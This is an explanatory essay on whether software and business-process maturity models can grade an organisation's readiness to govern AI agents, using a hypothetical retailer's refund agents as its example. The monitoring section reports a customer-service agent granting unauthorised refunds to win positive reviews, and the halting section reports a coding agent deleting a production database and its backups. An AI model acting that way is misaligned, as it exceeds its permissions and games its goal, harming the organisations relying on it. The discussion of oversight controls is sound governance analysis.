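# Can process maturity models grade an organisation's readiness to govern AI agents?

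## What a maturity assessment is and what governing an AI agent requires

A maturity model uses stated criteria to place an organisation, process or product on an ordered set of levels. Software engineers built the best-known models from the late 1980s, when the US military wanted to know which contractors could deliver software on time, and business process specialists later adapted them to other kinds of work. In 2026 the CMMI Institute, which maintains the successors to the early software models, extended maturity models to AI, as did several security bodies and researchers. Some of the new models are for organisations that run AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through software tools, with limited or no human approval of each step.

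Suppose a retailer lets AI agents pay any refund under $200 with no human representative present. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already sells part of this. Its product notice *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes agents that look up a customer's order history, calculate the refund and start the return while a human representative handles the conversation. The retailer's board asks how ready the company is to oversee its agents, and after some weeks of interviews a consultant answers "Level 3 out of 5". The board can compare that score with last year's or a competitor's, but how much it learns about the company's readiness depends on what the score is based on.

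### The parts of a maturity model

Any maturity score has six parts: a thing graded, a set of levels, criteria for each level, evidence, a scoring rule, and a claim that higher is better. The early software models had all six. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) graded how an organisation produced software, not the software itself. It used five levels, running from improvised work to continuous improvement. For each level above the lowest, it listed practices that an organisation should have in place, grouped into "key process areas", now more generally called practice areas. The retailer's consultant has to make the same choices, and the choice of what to grade is not obvious. It could be the whole company, the customer service department, the refund process or the agents themselves, and a good grade for one doesn't guarantee a good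 grade for another.

Evidence is whatever the assessors accept as a sign that a practice is in place. The earliest version relied heavily on a questionnaire of yes-no items. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) gives an example: "Is a formal procedure used to make estimates of software size?" A truthful yes shows that a procedure exists and that people use it, but not whether the estimates are good.

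The scoring rule combines many ratings into one level, and it can matter more than the ratings. Suppose the consultant gives the retailer 4 for its logs, 4 for its control of permissions, 3 for human approval and 1 for its ability to stop an agent that has gone wrong. Averaging puts the retailer at Level 3, but a rule that caps a company at the rating of its weakest area puts it at Level 1. Averaging lets good logs make up for a missing off switch, which is hard to defend because the company needs that switch when an agent goes wrong.

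The last element is the claim that a higher level is better, which gives organisations a reason to pay for an assessment. This is an empirical claim, so defining one level as higher than another does not make it true. Humphrey defined process capability as the inherent ability of a process to produce planned results. He warned that capability is not the same as performance, because an organisation's results at any given time also depend on things that no process controls, such as a customer's change of mind. On this view, a high level should make good results more likely but cannot guarantee them in any one case.

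An appraisal is the procedure by which assessors collect evidence, rate practices and award a maturity level. Paulk and colleagues described two kinds, one that an organisation undertakes to find its own weaknesses and one that a buyer uses to choose or monitor a contractor. Both may use the same criteria, but a bidder has an incentive to hide the faults that a company trying to improve would want to find. The retailer's board may begin an appraisal to find weaknesses, then discover that its sales team is using the result to win over buyers.

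### From quality control to process ladders

The idea comes from factory quality control. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how to distinguish ordinary variation in a manufacturing process from a sign that something had changed. W. Edwards Deming spread his approach, and Japanese industry, as Humphrey recounts, adopted it widely in the 1950s and 1960s. The approach centred on a cycle of planning a change, trying it, checking the results, and then making the change permanent or correcting it. Philip Crosby, an American quality manager, added levels in 1979 with a grid that described five stages in a company's handling of quality, from "uncertainty" to "certainty", so that managers could identify which stage their own company was at.

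In the early 1980s, an IBM quality group combined Crosby's stages with the assessments the company was making of its development laboratories. Meanwhile, the US Department of Defense was struggling with late software. An unpublished review of 17 major contracts, which Humphrey cites, found that no project was on time and that schedules averaging 28 months had slipped by 20 months. The Software Engineering Institute opened at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1984 to work on such failures, and in 1986 the Air Force asked it for a consistent way to identify the most capable contractors. Humphrey, the first director of the institute's software process programme, and colleagues there and at the MITRE Corporation responded in 1987 with a maturity framework and the yes-no questionnaire. Paulk and colleagues later complained that too many users mistook the questionnaire for the model itself,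 and the fuller Capability Maturity Model of 1991 was partly an attempt to correct this. Maturity models spread beyond software in the 2000s. The management writer Michael Hammer published one for business processes in 2007, and the Object Management Group, a standards consortium, issued another in 2008.

### How an agent differs from a script

Companies automated refunds long before they had agents. A conventional script might pay out whenever an order is less than 30 days old and costs less than $50. Somebody wrote that rule, an auditor can read it, and the same order always produces the same result. An agent receives a complaint in ordinary language and, without following steps written in advance, decides which records to look up, interprets the returns policy and chooses what to do next.

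The boundary is less clear than this contrast suggests. The fullest official treatment, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says at the outset that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It instead lists common features, chiefly some independence in planning and acting over multiple steps towards a user's goal. It notes that software agents are an old idea and that some run on fixed rules, but its guidance covers only those built on language models. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, launched the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, and her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as a world first. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and found no other formal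 framework devoted to agents. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), released in May after comments from more than 60 companies, adds case studies and notes that most business deployments are hybrids, in which fixed rules surround a component that can use discretion.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. A refund agent that can use its own judgement but can only read order records has much autonomy and little action-space. If it could issue payments but had to follow a fixed procedure, it would have a larger action-space and less autonomy. Human involvement also varies, from a person approving every action to a person only observing and perhaps auditing afterwards. Amazon's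 agents, which work beside a representative, are closer to having every action approved, while the retailer's are close to only being observed.

Unlike the script, an agent can also behave differently between runs on the same input, which causes much of the difficulty for assessment. IMDA calls this behaviour "inherently stochastic", meaning that it can be described only by probabilities. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a refund wrongly once in a thousand cases, at random. A tester who tries it 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no error (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), but over 20,000 refunds the company should expect about 20 wrong payments. IMDA therefore advises companies to test at scale, over varied cases, and to repeat the same test several times.

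### The tasks of governing an agent

Agent governance is how an organisation decides what its agents may do, monitors them, stops them and takes responsibility for the results. IMDA arranges its advice under four headings: assess and bound the risks, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. IMDA does not grade organisations, but its advice can be grouped into seven tasks that a maturity model for agents would have to grade.

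The company must first know which agents it has and who owns each. This can be hard because staff can create agents quickly. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply with no central management, and proposes a central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity and links it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent.

Each agent should also have a unique identity that other systems can verify, and only the access its task needs, preferably for a limited time. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA prefers limits in the surrounding system to limits in the agent's instructions, so the retailer should set its $200 ceiling in the payment software, where the agent cannot exceed it. IMDA admits that present identity systems work poorly for agents that serve several users at once or create sub-agents. Many companies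 lack more basic controls. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) cites IBM's finding that 92% of AI-related breaches involved organisations without basic access controls.

Some actions then need a human's approval before they happen. IMDA suggests checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It counts payments as irreversible, though it also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount go to a person. In one of its case studies, the software firm Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review at each step was realistic. Its agent now handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must sign off. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include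 security changes. The drug company MSD similarly sorts its agents into five levels of agency and gives the higher levels heavier review. Like a maturity model, this is a scale of levels, but it ranks how independent the agents are rather than how well MSD governs them.

Monitoring is harder than keeping logs, because agents produce more records than anyone can read. IMDA recommends statistical searches for odd behaviour, automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access, and sometimes other agents as monitors. Checking records one at a time can miss a problem. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises a report by Barbara Booth of CNBC about a customer-service agent that granted unauthorised refunds in pursuit of positive reviews. The summary gives little detail, but each refund might have passed as ordinary generosity, with the pattern visible only in the rising total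 or its correlation with the reviews.

When monitoring finds a problem, the company has to be able to stop the agent quickly. Mills reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a production database and all its backups in nine seconds. A supervisor can't read an alert, understand it and stop the agent in that time. For actions this fast, either the stop has to be automatic or the agent must not have permission to take them. IMDA advises companies to block actions by default when the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, and to keep a fallback for the work that a halted agent leaves undone.

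Incident response after an AI agent fails includes tracing the steps that led to the failure, preserving the records, repairing the damage and changing the tests so that they would catch it next time. Fewer than half of businesses have a formal process for managing AI incidents, according to a BSI study of October 2026 that Mills cites, although three in four had experienced an AI failure in the past year.

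Finally, somebody must answer for the results. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. It divides the duties among senior leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and advises setting out the obligations of outside suppliers in contracts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses, a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted bereavement fares. Unlike that chatbot, which only gave information, the retailer's agents pay out money.

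### Three meanings of readiness

When the board asks how ready the company is, it may mean any of three things. The first is adoption, or whether the company already uses agents. Raji and Bashir quote KPMG figures in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from about 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. Such figures measure enthusiasm and perhaps technical skill, but a company can deploy agents in an afternoon without doing any of the seven tasks.

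Readiness can also mean that a company is able to oversee agents, with an inventory, limits on permissions, trained reviewers and a way to halt an agent. This is closer to what a board should want, and a company could have much of it before it runs any agents. But an approval step can still catch nothing, because people come to trust a system that is usually right, and reviewers who face hundreds of requests a day tire of them.

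The most demanding sense is demonstrated oversight, where the company has evidence that its controls work. IMDA gives an example from City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose internal agent answers questions about the business. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in through seven accounts with different access rights, covering four domains of data, and used indirect questions to try to make the agent reveal what each account should not see. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. Human review needs testing too. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action, since a low rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping, although it may equally mean that the agent is nearly always right. To find out which, the retailer could add some plainly wrong refunds to the queue and count how many its reviewers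 stop.

The consultant's Level 3 might rest on any of these, and the board cannot tell which from the number. Extending maturity models to agents therefore raises two questions. The first is whether staged levels suit systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. Most of the older models are staged, meaning they fix the practices for each level and require an organisation to meet every lower level first. The second is whether a level shows that an organisation governs its agents, or only that it has documents saying it does.

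## How the software capability models define and award levels

The consultant's Level 3 belongs to a tradition whose best-known model is version 1.1 of the Capability Maturity Model for Software (CMM), which Paulk and colleagues published in 1993. Later models use different vocabulary and appraisal procedures, but an organisation still earns a level in much the same way.

### What the buyer needed to know

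The US Defense Department has to choose a software contractor before the software exists. It can compare prices and promised delivery dates, but it cannot test the product, and a bidder's past success may be a poor guide. Paulk and colleagues observed that even undisciplined organisations sometimes produce excellent software, usually because a dedicated team made a heroic effort. If those people leave, the next project may fail. The CMM therefore focuses on the organisation's process for producing software, which is meant to outlast particular people.

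Paulk and colleagues expected three improvements as an organisation rose through the levels. If ten projects of the same size were all due on 1 May, a more mature organisation's average delivery date should be closer to 1 May, and the individual dates should cluster more tightly around it. The organisation should also be able to promise an earlier date, because it spends less time correcting mistakes. They expected similar gains in cost and quality, which later studies set out to test.

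Paulk and colleagues had two reservations about this forecast. First, new technologies and unprecedented systems make results more variable, so a mature process predicts them less well. AI agents are still a new technology for most companies, so the forecast is weakest where the retailer's board would most like to rely on it. Second, very few organisations were at Levels 4 and 5 in 1993, so Paulk and colleagues defined those levels mainly by analogy with other industries.

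### Five levels and 52 goals

The CMM has 18 key process areas and 52 goals. Each area belongs to a single level and has two to four of the goals.

| Level | What the organisation has | Key process areas | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Improvised work that depends on individuals | None | 0 |
| 2. Repeatable | Basic project management, so that teams can repeat earlier successes | Requirements management; project planning; project tracking and oversight; subcontract management; quality assurance; configuration management | 20 |
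| 3. Defined | A standard process for the whole organisation | Organisation process focus; organisation process definition; training programme; integrated software management; software product engineering; intergroup coordination; peer reviews | 17 |
| 4. Managed | Numerical targets and measured limits for the process and the product | Quantitative process management; software quality management | 6 |
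| 5. Optimizing | Continuous improvement guided by measurement | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management | 9 |

Level 1 has no requirements, so every organisation starts there. At Level 2, managers make realistic plans, track cost and schedule, and control changes, but two projects in the same organisation may work quite differently. At Level 3, projects share a standard process, which each adapts to its own needs. A Level 4 organisation measures that process and can distinguish a meaningful change from random variation. At Level 5, the organisation uses the measurements to find the causes of defects and try out better methods. Paulk and colleagues argued that each level lays the foundation for the next. They estimated that reaching Level 2 could take several years and each later step would usually take about two years.

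A goal describes a result, such as "Changes to identified software work products are controlled." Below the goals are key practices, which are the activities and resources that normally achieve them. The CMM arranges the practices of every area under five headings, the "common features". One of these, activities performed, covers the work itself. The other four concern whether the work will last:

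- Commitment to perform, which usually means a written policy and the backing of senior managers.
- Ability to perform, meaning money, staff and training.
- Measurement and analysis of how the work is going.
- Verifying implementation, through reviews and audits.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Overview of the Capability Maturity Model* describes these four as the factors that make a process part of an organisation's culture. A company might hold careful code reviews for a year because one manager insists on them. With a policy, a budget, trained reviewers and regular audits, the reviews are more likely to continue after that manager leaves. An assessor who visits for a week or two cannot see whether a practice lasts, so they rely on all four as indirect signs, because these arrangements usually make practices last.

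### From a written goal to a rating

Software quality assurance, one of the Level 2 areas, shows how an assessor gets from a goal to a rating. It is also the area most like the oversight of agents, because it involves checking whether others' work follows the rules. Its four goals are that the organisation plans its checks, verifies objectively that products and activities comply with the applicable standards, tells the people affected what it found, and has senior managers deal with any breach that the project cannot resolve itself.

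The manual of key practices from the Software Engineering Institute (1993) lists 17 practices for software quality assurance. Eight are activities, such as writing a quality assurance plan, auditing selected products before delivery and following each deviation until somebody corrects it. Another is a written policy that lets the quality group report to senior management without going through the project manager. According to the manual, an employee who reports to the project manager may be reluctant to stop a test, even over a serious breach. Four more practices deal with staff, funding and training, and one compares the group's work and spending with its plan. The last three are reviews of the group, including one by outside experts.

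An assessor can therefore ask for fairly specific items, including the policy, an organisation chart, the plan, the audit reports, the log of deviations, and the name of the senior manager who receives unresolved problems. The assessor can then use interviews to check the documents against one another. They might pick a deviation from the log, ask the engineer concerned what happened, and ask the senior manager whether the problem reached them.

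In the appraisal that Paulk and colleagues describe, representatives of the site complete a questionnaire, and a trained team uses the answers to decide where to look more closely. The team visits the site, interviews staff, reads documents and lists the strengths and weaknesses it finds. It then produces a profile of which areas the organisation has and has not satisfied. An area can pass despite some weaknesses, as long as none is a major problem that prevents the organisation from achieving a goal.

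Suppose a contractor's plan promises monthly audits, and the records show one each month from January to April but none after the project fell behind schedule in May. The contractor has a plan, a policy and a trained group, but it stopped checking when the pressure to cut corners was greatest. It has therefore probably failed the goal of verifying compliance, and with it the whole area. The team could reasonably pass the area if it learns that the auditors had switched to checking every release instead.

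The team has this latitude because, as Paulk (1998) explains, only the CMM's levels, areas and goals count as requirements. The practices are guidance, and an organisation can meet a goal by other means if it can justify them. Small changes in the wording of a goal can therefore matter a good deal. *The Impact of Evolving the Capability Maturity Model to Version 1.1* (1994) reports that version 1.1 replaced "independently" with "objectively" in the goal on verifying compliance, one of many changes that made the practices easier to implement. Under the newer wording, a team that builds an agent might argue that it can check the agent objectively itself.

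### The rule for awarding a level

An organisation earns a level by satisfying every goal in every area at that level and all lower levels. Level 2 requires 20 goals in 6 areas, and Level 3 requires 37 goals in 13 areas in total. The levels are non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. The contractor that stopped its audits stays at Level 1 even if it satisfies the other 19 Level 2 goals and runs excellent peer reviews, which belong to Level 3.

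A rule this strict suits the oversight of agents, but it gives the same grade to an organisation that fails one goal and one that fails all 20. Only the profile of areas shows the difference, so a board that receives the level without the profile misses most of what the assessors learned.

The meaning of a level also depends on which organisation it describes. In the CMM, an organisation is a unit, often only part of a company, whose projects share a top manager and common policies. Paulk and colleagues acknowledged that a large company can draw this boundary by different criteria, such as location, profit centre or type of product. Even within one boundary, the choice of projects to examine can change the result. They warned that comparing two results without knowing the scope of each is "problematic". The retailer could truthfully advertise a Level 3 that covers its software department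 but not the customer service unit that runs the refund agents.

### Staged and continuous forms

The CMM's success led people in neighbouring fields, such as systems engineering, to develop similar models. A company that built both hardware and software could end up paying for several models, each with its own structure, training and appraisals. The Software Engineering Institute responded around 2000 with Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which merged the software model with one for systems engineering and one for integrated product development. The CMMI Institute took over CMMI in the following decade.

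The CMM existed only in staged form. CMMI added a continuous form, which grades each area separately and reports the grades as a profile. Each area's grade is called a capability level, which is unrelated to how capable an AI model is. The CMMI Institute's introduction to appraisals gives capability levels from 0 to 3 and maturity levels from 1 to 5. At capability level 0, an organisation does not fully carry out the process. At level 1 it does, at level 2 it also plans and monitors the work, and at level 3 it does all this using a version of an organisation-wide standard process.

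In the continuous form, the retailer could choose to raise its ability to halt an agent to capability level 3 before improving anything else. The board would then see a profile, perhaps 3 for halting agents, 2 for permissions and 1 for incident response, and could decide whether those differences matched its risks. The two forms have the same content, and an organisation can convert a profile into a maturity level, but it cannot recover the profile from that single number. In version 1.3 of CMMI, released in 2010, maturity level 2 requires capability level 2 in every area assigned to that level, and maturity level 3 requires capability level 3 in every area assigned to maturity levels 2 and 3.

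More recent versions sort the practices in each area by level, so an organisation works on an area such as planning at several levels, with more demanding practices each time. In the CMM, by contrast, planning belonged to Level 2 and reappeared at Level 3 in an area with a different name.

### Work products and statements as evidence

Early appraisals were laborious because the team had to find the evidence for each activity itself. According to an account on InformIT, a publisher's website, CMMI's developers thought this would take too long with a larger model. Some people also doubted that two teams would reach the same conclusion about the same organisation. The Software Engineering Institute had already tried to make appraisals more uniform with its *CMM Appraisal Framework* (1995), which set common requirements for any method that rated organisations against the CMM. For CMMI, it wrote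 a single official method, the Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI).

SCAMPI accepts two kinds of evidence. Artifacts are products of the work, such as plans, meeting records and test results. Affirmations are statements by the people who do or manage the work, usually in interviews. Version 1.2 stopped requiring the questionnaire, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMMI v1.2 Upgrade Training, Module 3* (2006).

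The two kinds of evidence make up for each other's faults, since a document can describe work that nobody does and a manager can sincerely describe work that leaves no trace. But both usually come from the organisation under appraisal. Under SCAMPI, its staff typically gather and organise the documents before the appraisal team arrives, which saves time and gives them some control over what the team sees first. An agent that pays refunds leaves much fuller records than a committee does, so an assessor could in principle examine thousands of its decisions, which SCAMPI permits but does not require.

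The team turns the evidence into a level in several steps, whose order the Software Engineering Institute (2001) set out in the handbook for version 1.1:

1. The team checks the evidence and judges how far the organisation has implemented each practice, on a scale that runs in later versions from "fully" through "largely" and "partially" to "not implemented".
2. It rates each goal. A goal normally passes only if the organisation has implemented all its practices at least largely and the remaining weaknesses do not seriously threaten it.
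3. It decides which process areas the organisation has satisfied.
4. It awards a maturity level, a profile of capability levels, or both.

The word "largely" allows some tolerance in rating individual practices, but a single failed goal still blocks the level. Assessors therefore use most of their discretion when judging practices and weighing weaknesses, and an outsider who sees only the final number cannot tell how they used it.

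An appraisal team cannot inspect every project, so it takes a sample. The CMMI Institute's *Coverage Rule 1 for Basic Units* applies to groups of similar projects or teams. In each group, at least one project must supply both artifacts and affirmations for every area that such projects carry out. This is reasonable if the projects are alike. A company with 60 agents would have to decide which are alike, and an agent that answers questions about refunds would poorly represent one that pays them.

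Of SCAMPI's three classes, only class A, the most rigorous, produces an official level. Class B needs both kinds of evidence but yields no rating, while class C needs only one kind and serves as a quick look. Under the 2011 version of the method, a class A team must finish its examination within 90 days, and the level is then valid for up to three years. That period may suit a department that changes its procedures slowly, but the retailer might replace the AI model inside its refund agent several times before the level expires. Each replacement could change how the agent behaves while the level remained valid.

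### The ISO scheme for a single process

The international standard ISO/IEC 15504 set out a parallel scheme that grades one process at a time. Its measurement rules moved to ISO/IEC 33020 in 2015. The two traditions were always closely linked. The Software Engineering Institute took part in ISO's work from the early 1990s, and its 2001 handbook, *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1*, also supports assessments under ISO/IEC 15504.

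The standard has six capability levels. Each one above the lowest has one or two process attributes, which are properties that an assessor can look for in any process. These are the names in the 2015 standard:

| Capability level | Process attributes |
|---|---|
| 0. Incomplete | None |
| 1. Performed | Process performance |
| 2. Managed | Performance management; work product management |
| 3. Established | Process definition; process deployment |
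| 4. Predictable | Quantitative analysis; quantitative control |
| 5. Innovating | Process innovation; innovation implementation |

The assessor rates each attribute by how far the process achieves it. Up to 15% counts as "not achieved", above 15% and up to 50% as "partially achieved", above 50% and up to 85% as "largely achieved", and anything higher as "fully achieved". A process reaches a level when it at least largely achieves the attributes of that level and fully achieves those of all lower levels.

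Suppose an assessor examines the retailer's process for approving large refunds. The assessor rates every attribute up to Level 3 as fully achieved except work product management, a Level 2 attribute, which is only largely achieved because the approval records are incomplete. The process is at Level 2, since a level's own attributes need only be largely achieved. It cannot reach Level 3, which requires all lower-level attributes to be fully achieved. Completing the records would raise the process to Level 3 even if the reviewers judged refunds no better than before.

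The percentages express an assessor's judgement of the evidence for an attribute, so they are less exact than they look. Two careful assessors could easily arrive at 83% and 87%, which fall on opposite sides of the line between "largely" and "fully". The percentages also don't directly measure how often a process succeeds, so an approval process rated 90% on every attribute does not necessarily stop 90% of wrong refunds.

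The ISO scheme suits agents better than the CMM in one respect, because a process reaches Level 1 only if it achieves its purpose. The people who describe the process have to define that purpose as a set of outcomes, so what Level 1 shows depends heavily on who writes them. If one outcome is that no agent pays more than $200 without approval, the assessor has to find out whether any agent has done so. The assessor can accept a document as evidence if the outcome is only that the company has a policy on large refunds.

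### What the models leave open

All these schemes specify what an organisation must do but let it choose how. Paulk and colleagues made this a principle of the CMM, and the manual of key practices includes deliberately flexible phrases such as "as appropriate" so that the same criteria can fit different organisations. The CMM does not recommend particular technologies, address expertise in particular fields or explain how to hire good people. However, its practices reflect the habits of large government contractors, so other users have to adapt them.

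This generality is the main reason to think such models can extend to new subjects. The goals of quality assurance depend little on software, and someone could quickly rewrite them for hospital care or for agents. In 2023 ISACA, the professional association that owns the CMMI Institute, added data management, people management and virtual work to CMMI's five existing domains, which included security and safety. Appraisers can also use SCAMPI with models other than CMMI. The ISO scheme is the most general, because it keeps its levels separate from its descriptions of processes. Anyone who can describe the purpose and outcomes of a process for halting an agent can grade that process on the existing scale.

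The drawback is that the criteria barely assess quality. The Software Engineering Institute conceded in its 1993 manual that the CMM places no "goodness" requirements on a process and requires only that it be reasonable, meaning that people practise, document, enforce, teach and measure it, and can improve it. The manual's example is a company that estimates the length of its projects by rolling dice. The company could document this method and follow it faithfully, but could not improve it, because the results depend only on chance. Asking the resident expert might give excellent estimates, but would also fail the test because nobody else could learn to do what the expert does. A structured method by which several experts reach a consensus would pass.

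Stochastic behaviour does not disqualify an AI agent under these criteria. The dice fail because nobody can make them estimate better, whereas the retailer can change its agent's instructions, tools or permissions and measure whether it makes fewer mistakes. The harder problem is that the criteria are weak. If the quality assurance goal were rewritten for the refund agent, it would require the company to verify objectively that payments follow its refund policy. The company could satisfy that goal by having trained staff check 100 of its 20,000 refunds each month, on schedule, even though a sample that small would usually miss an error that affects one refund in a thousand.

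## What the business process maturity models grade

The retailer may find a closer match in models that grade business processes, since paying refunds is not software development. A business process is a set of coordinated activities that serve one business goal, for example the steps from a customer's complaint to the refund. Business process management (BPM) is the discipline of designing, monitoring and improving such processes. BPM maturity models differ considerably in what they grade and how they define "governance".

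### From a bank's operations to a general standard

In early 2002, managers in the technology and operations division of Nedbank, a South African bank, were pleased with what the CMM had done for their software. According to the history in the *Business Process Maturity Model (BPMM)* from the Object Management Group (OMG), more than 80% of their business was operations, so they expected larger gains if the same principles worked there. They paid TeraQuest Metrics, a consultancy, to develop a "Service Operations CMM". Companies in several other industries then applied it, and its authors came to think that its practices suited almost any product or service. They turned it into a general model, which OMG published in June 2008. Two of the three authors, Bill Curtis and Charles Weber, had also helped write the CMM, and the third, Tony Gardiner, worked for Nedbank.

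The model's purpose was close to what the retailer's board wants. In *The Business Process Maturity Model (BPMM)*, Curtis and Alden (2007) complained that managers could not assess the risk that immature processes posed to large IT projects. OMG's *Business Process Maturity Model* (2008) gives its motivation as "improving organizational readiness for technology deployment", because many expensive software projects had failed through weaknesses in the organisations receiving them. The same reasoning applies to agents. If the retailer's three call centres follow three unwritten refund policies, nobody can tell an agent which policy to apply.

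The five levels closely follow the CMM's, though some names differ: Initial, Managed, Standardized, Predictable and Innovating. "Managed" is Level 4 in the CMM but Level 2 here, where managers stabilise the work inside each unit. At Level 3, units share standard processes that draw on the best local practices. Level 4 requires processes to be statistically stable.

Curtis has described the haphazard measurement at Level 1 as "the march of 1000 spreadsheets", according to Column 2's *Selecting A Business Process Maturity Model*. The OMG model differs from the CMM mainly in its unit of work. The CMM grades how a project runs, while the OMG model starts with the "work unit", a group of people to whom managers assign a share of the work, and at Level 3 moves to processes that run across the whole business.

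The model has 30 process areas (another name for practice areas), with 9 at Level 2, 10 at Level 3, 5 at Level 4 and 6 at Level 5. Each area has goals for the work itself and "institutionalization" goals, which, like the CMM's common features, show whether the work is likely to last.

Brown's *Business Process Maturity Model* lists seven forms of evidence that an appraisal team can use in grading. Five are documents or interviews, as in a CMMI appraisal. The other two are quantitative, and one covers the performance of a process, its outcomes and its business results. An appraiser could therefore count the refund agent's error rate as evidence in its own right, though this does not mean that the model requires such data.

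One of the nine areas at Level 2 is "Organizational Business Governance", which Flevy, a seller of business presentations, summarises as keeping business processes in line with the organisation's objectives. Checking that people follow the rules falls under a separate practice, "objectively assure conformance", on the institutionalization side of the model. During the public review of the draft, an IBM employee proposed separating externally imposed rules from those a company sets itself. The issue list for OMG's *Business Process Maturity Model* records the authors' reply that nobody agreed on such distinctions, so "conformance" would cover both. The broader term suits the retailer because a single payment by its agent could break both consumer law and company policy.

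### De Bruin's objections

Tonia de Bruin, a doctoral researcher at Queensland University of Technology, sent OMG seven objections to the draft in July 2007. She thought that most of the input had come from technical and software companies, that the drafters had consulted too few others, and that OMG was rushing to set a standard before the field had agreed on its terms. She found the model convoluted and doubted that it would stay relevant in a changing organisation. She thought its questions were so general that any company organised into traditional departments would answer yes to them. She also complained that strategic matters appeared only vaguely, at Levels 4 and 5, so a company could spend a long time improving its processes before finding that they did not matter to its strategy. Finally, she asked whether the field had learned nothing about consulting widely first from the earlier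 proliferation of CMMs, which CMMI had to merge.

De Bruin was developing a rival model that she hoped would be widely accepted, so she was not a neutral critic. But of the 36 issues on its list, OMG has closed 34, most of them corrections to wording, and her complaint is still open. Version 1.0 remains the latest.

The objection about strategy is only partly right, because the published model's governance area is at Level 2. She was right that the model, at more than 490 pages, is hard to digest. For governing agents, the most serious objection is that ordinary companies would pass too easily. If almost every company with departments and managers meets a criterion, meeting it is weak evidence that a company can control an agent.

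### Six factors and thirty capability areas

De Bruin's own model came from her work with Michael Rosemann, also at Queensland University of Technology. In *Towards a Business Process Management Maturity Model*, Rosemann and de Bruin (2005) set out to grade how well an organisation manages its processes in general, not how well any one process runs, and divided this into six factors. Between 2005 and 2009 de Bruin added five "capability areas" under each factor. These are practice areas, like the OMG's process areas.

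| Factor | Capability areas |
|---|---|
| Strategic alignment | Improvement planning; link between strategy and process capability; enterprise process architecture; process measures; customers and stakeholders |
| Governance | Decision making; roles and responsibilities; link between process metrics and performance; standards; compliance |
| Methods | Design and modelling; implementation and execution; monitoring and control; improvement and innovation; project and programme management |
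| Information technology | The same five areas as for methods, applied to software tools |
| People | Skills and expertise; knowledge of process management; education; collaboration; process management leaders |
| Culture | Responsiveness to change; values and beliefs; attitudes and behaviours; leaders' attention to process; social networks |

The areas came from Delphi studies, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and revise their views after seeing a summary of the group's answers. De Bruin (2009) reports in *Business Process Management* that 11 of the 21 experts invited to the governance study completed it. The list reflects what a small group of specialists thought important in 2005, long before anyone had to manage an agent built on a language model. It has lasted well within the field. The second edition of the *BPM Handbook*, which Rosemann co-edited, describes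 the six factors as "well-established core elements" of the discipline.

The organisation's own staff grade it by survey. An early version had more than 300 questions and was completed by 15 people from three business lines of an Australian organisation. The questions cover two properties of each practice: coverage, or how far it extends through the organisation, and proficiency, or how good people perceive it to be. This distinction would be useful for agents, because the retailer might require human approval for every agent (high coverage) but have reviewers who approve everything (low proficiency). However, these reviewers may be the ones answering the survey, and they are unlikely to report that they approve things without checking them.

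In 2006, de Bruin tried the extended model on a mining company with about 4,500 employees. She averaged the staff's answers on a five-point scale, which gave 3.32 for people, 3.15 for culture, 2.97 for strategic alignment, 2.73 for governance, 2.66 for methods and 2.43 for information technology. Because the model is continuous, it reports a separate score for each factor, but each score is still an average. A company could score 2.73 for governance because its governance is mediocre throughout, or because it has excellent standards but nobody in charge.

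The model has five stages with names from the CMM. Rosemann and de Bruin defined level 5 as the most sophisticated way to manage processes, but "not identical to the best way", and left each organisation to choose its target level. The retailer could sensibly aim for a higher level for an agent that pays out money than for one that answers questions about opening hours.

The Delphi panel defined governance as establishing "relevant and transparent accountability and decision-making processes to guide and reward actions". The five areas mostly concern how a company manages its process management, although the definition sounds close to agent governance. Decision making, for example, covers who chooses which processes to improve as well as who decides within a process. De Bruin's examples of standards range from health and safety rules to a requirement that everyone draw process diagrams in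 the same notation. A company could get much of a good governance score for consistent diagrams and clear committees, even if it had no way to halt a process that had gone wrong.

### Separate grades for the process and the company

Michael Hammer's Process and Enterprise Maturity Model of 2007 gives two sets of grades. The first is for a single process, such as refunds, and has five "enablers":

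- Design: how completely the company has specified the way people should carry out the process.
- Performers: the people who carry it out, and their knowledge, skills and behaviour.
- Owner: a senior executive who is responsible for the process and its results.
- Infrastructure: the information and management systems that support it.
- Metrics: the measures the company uses to track its performance.

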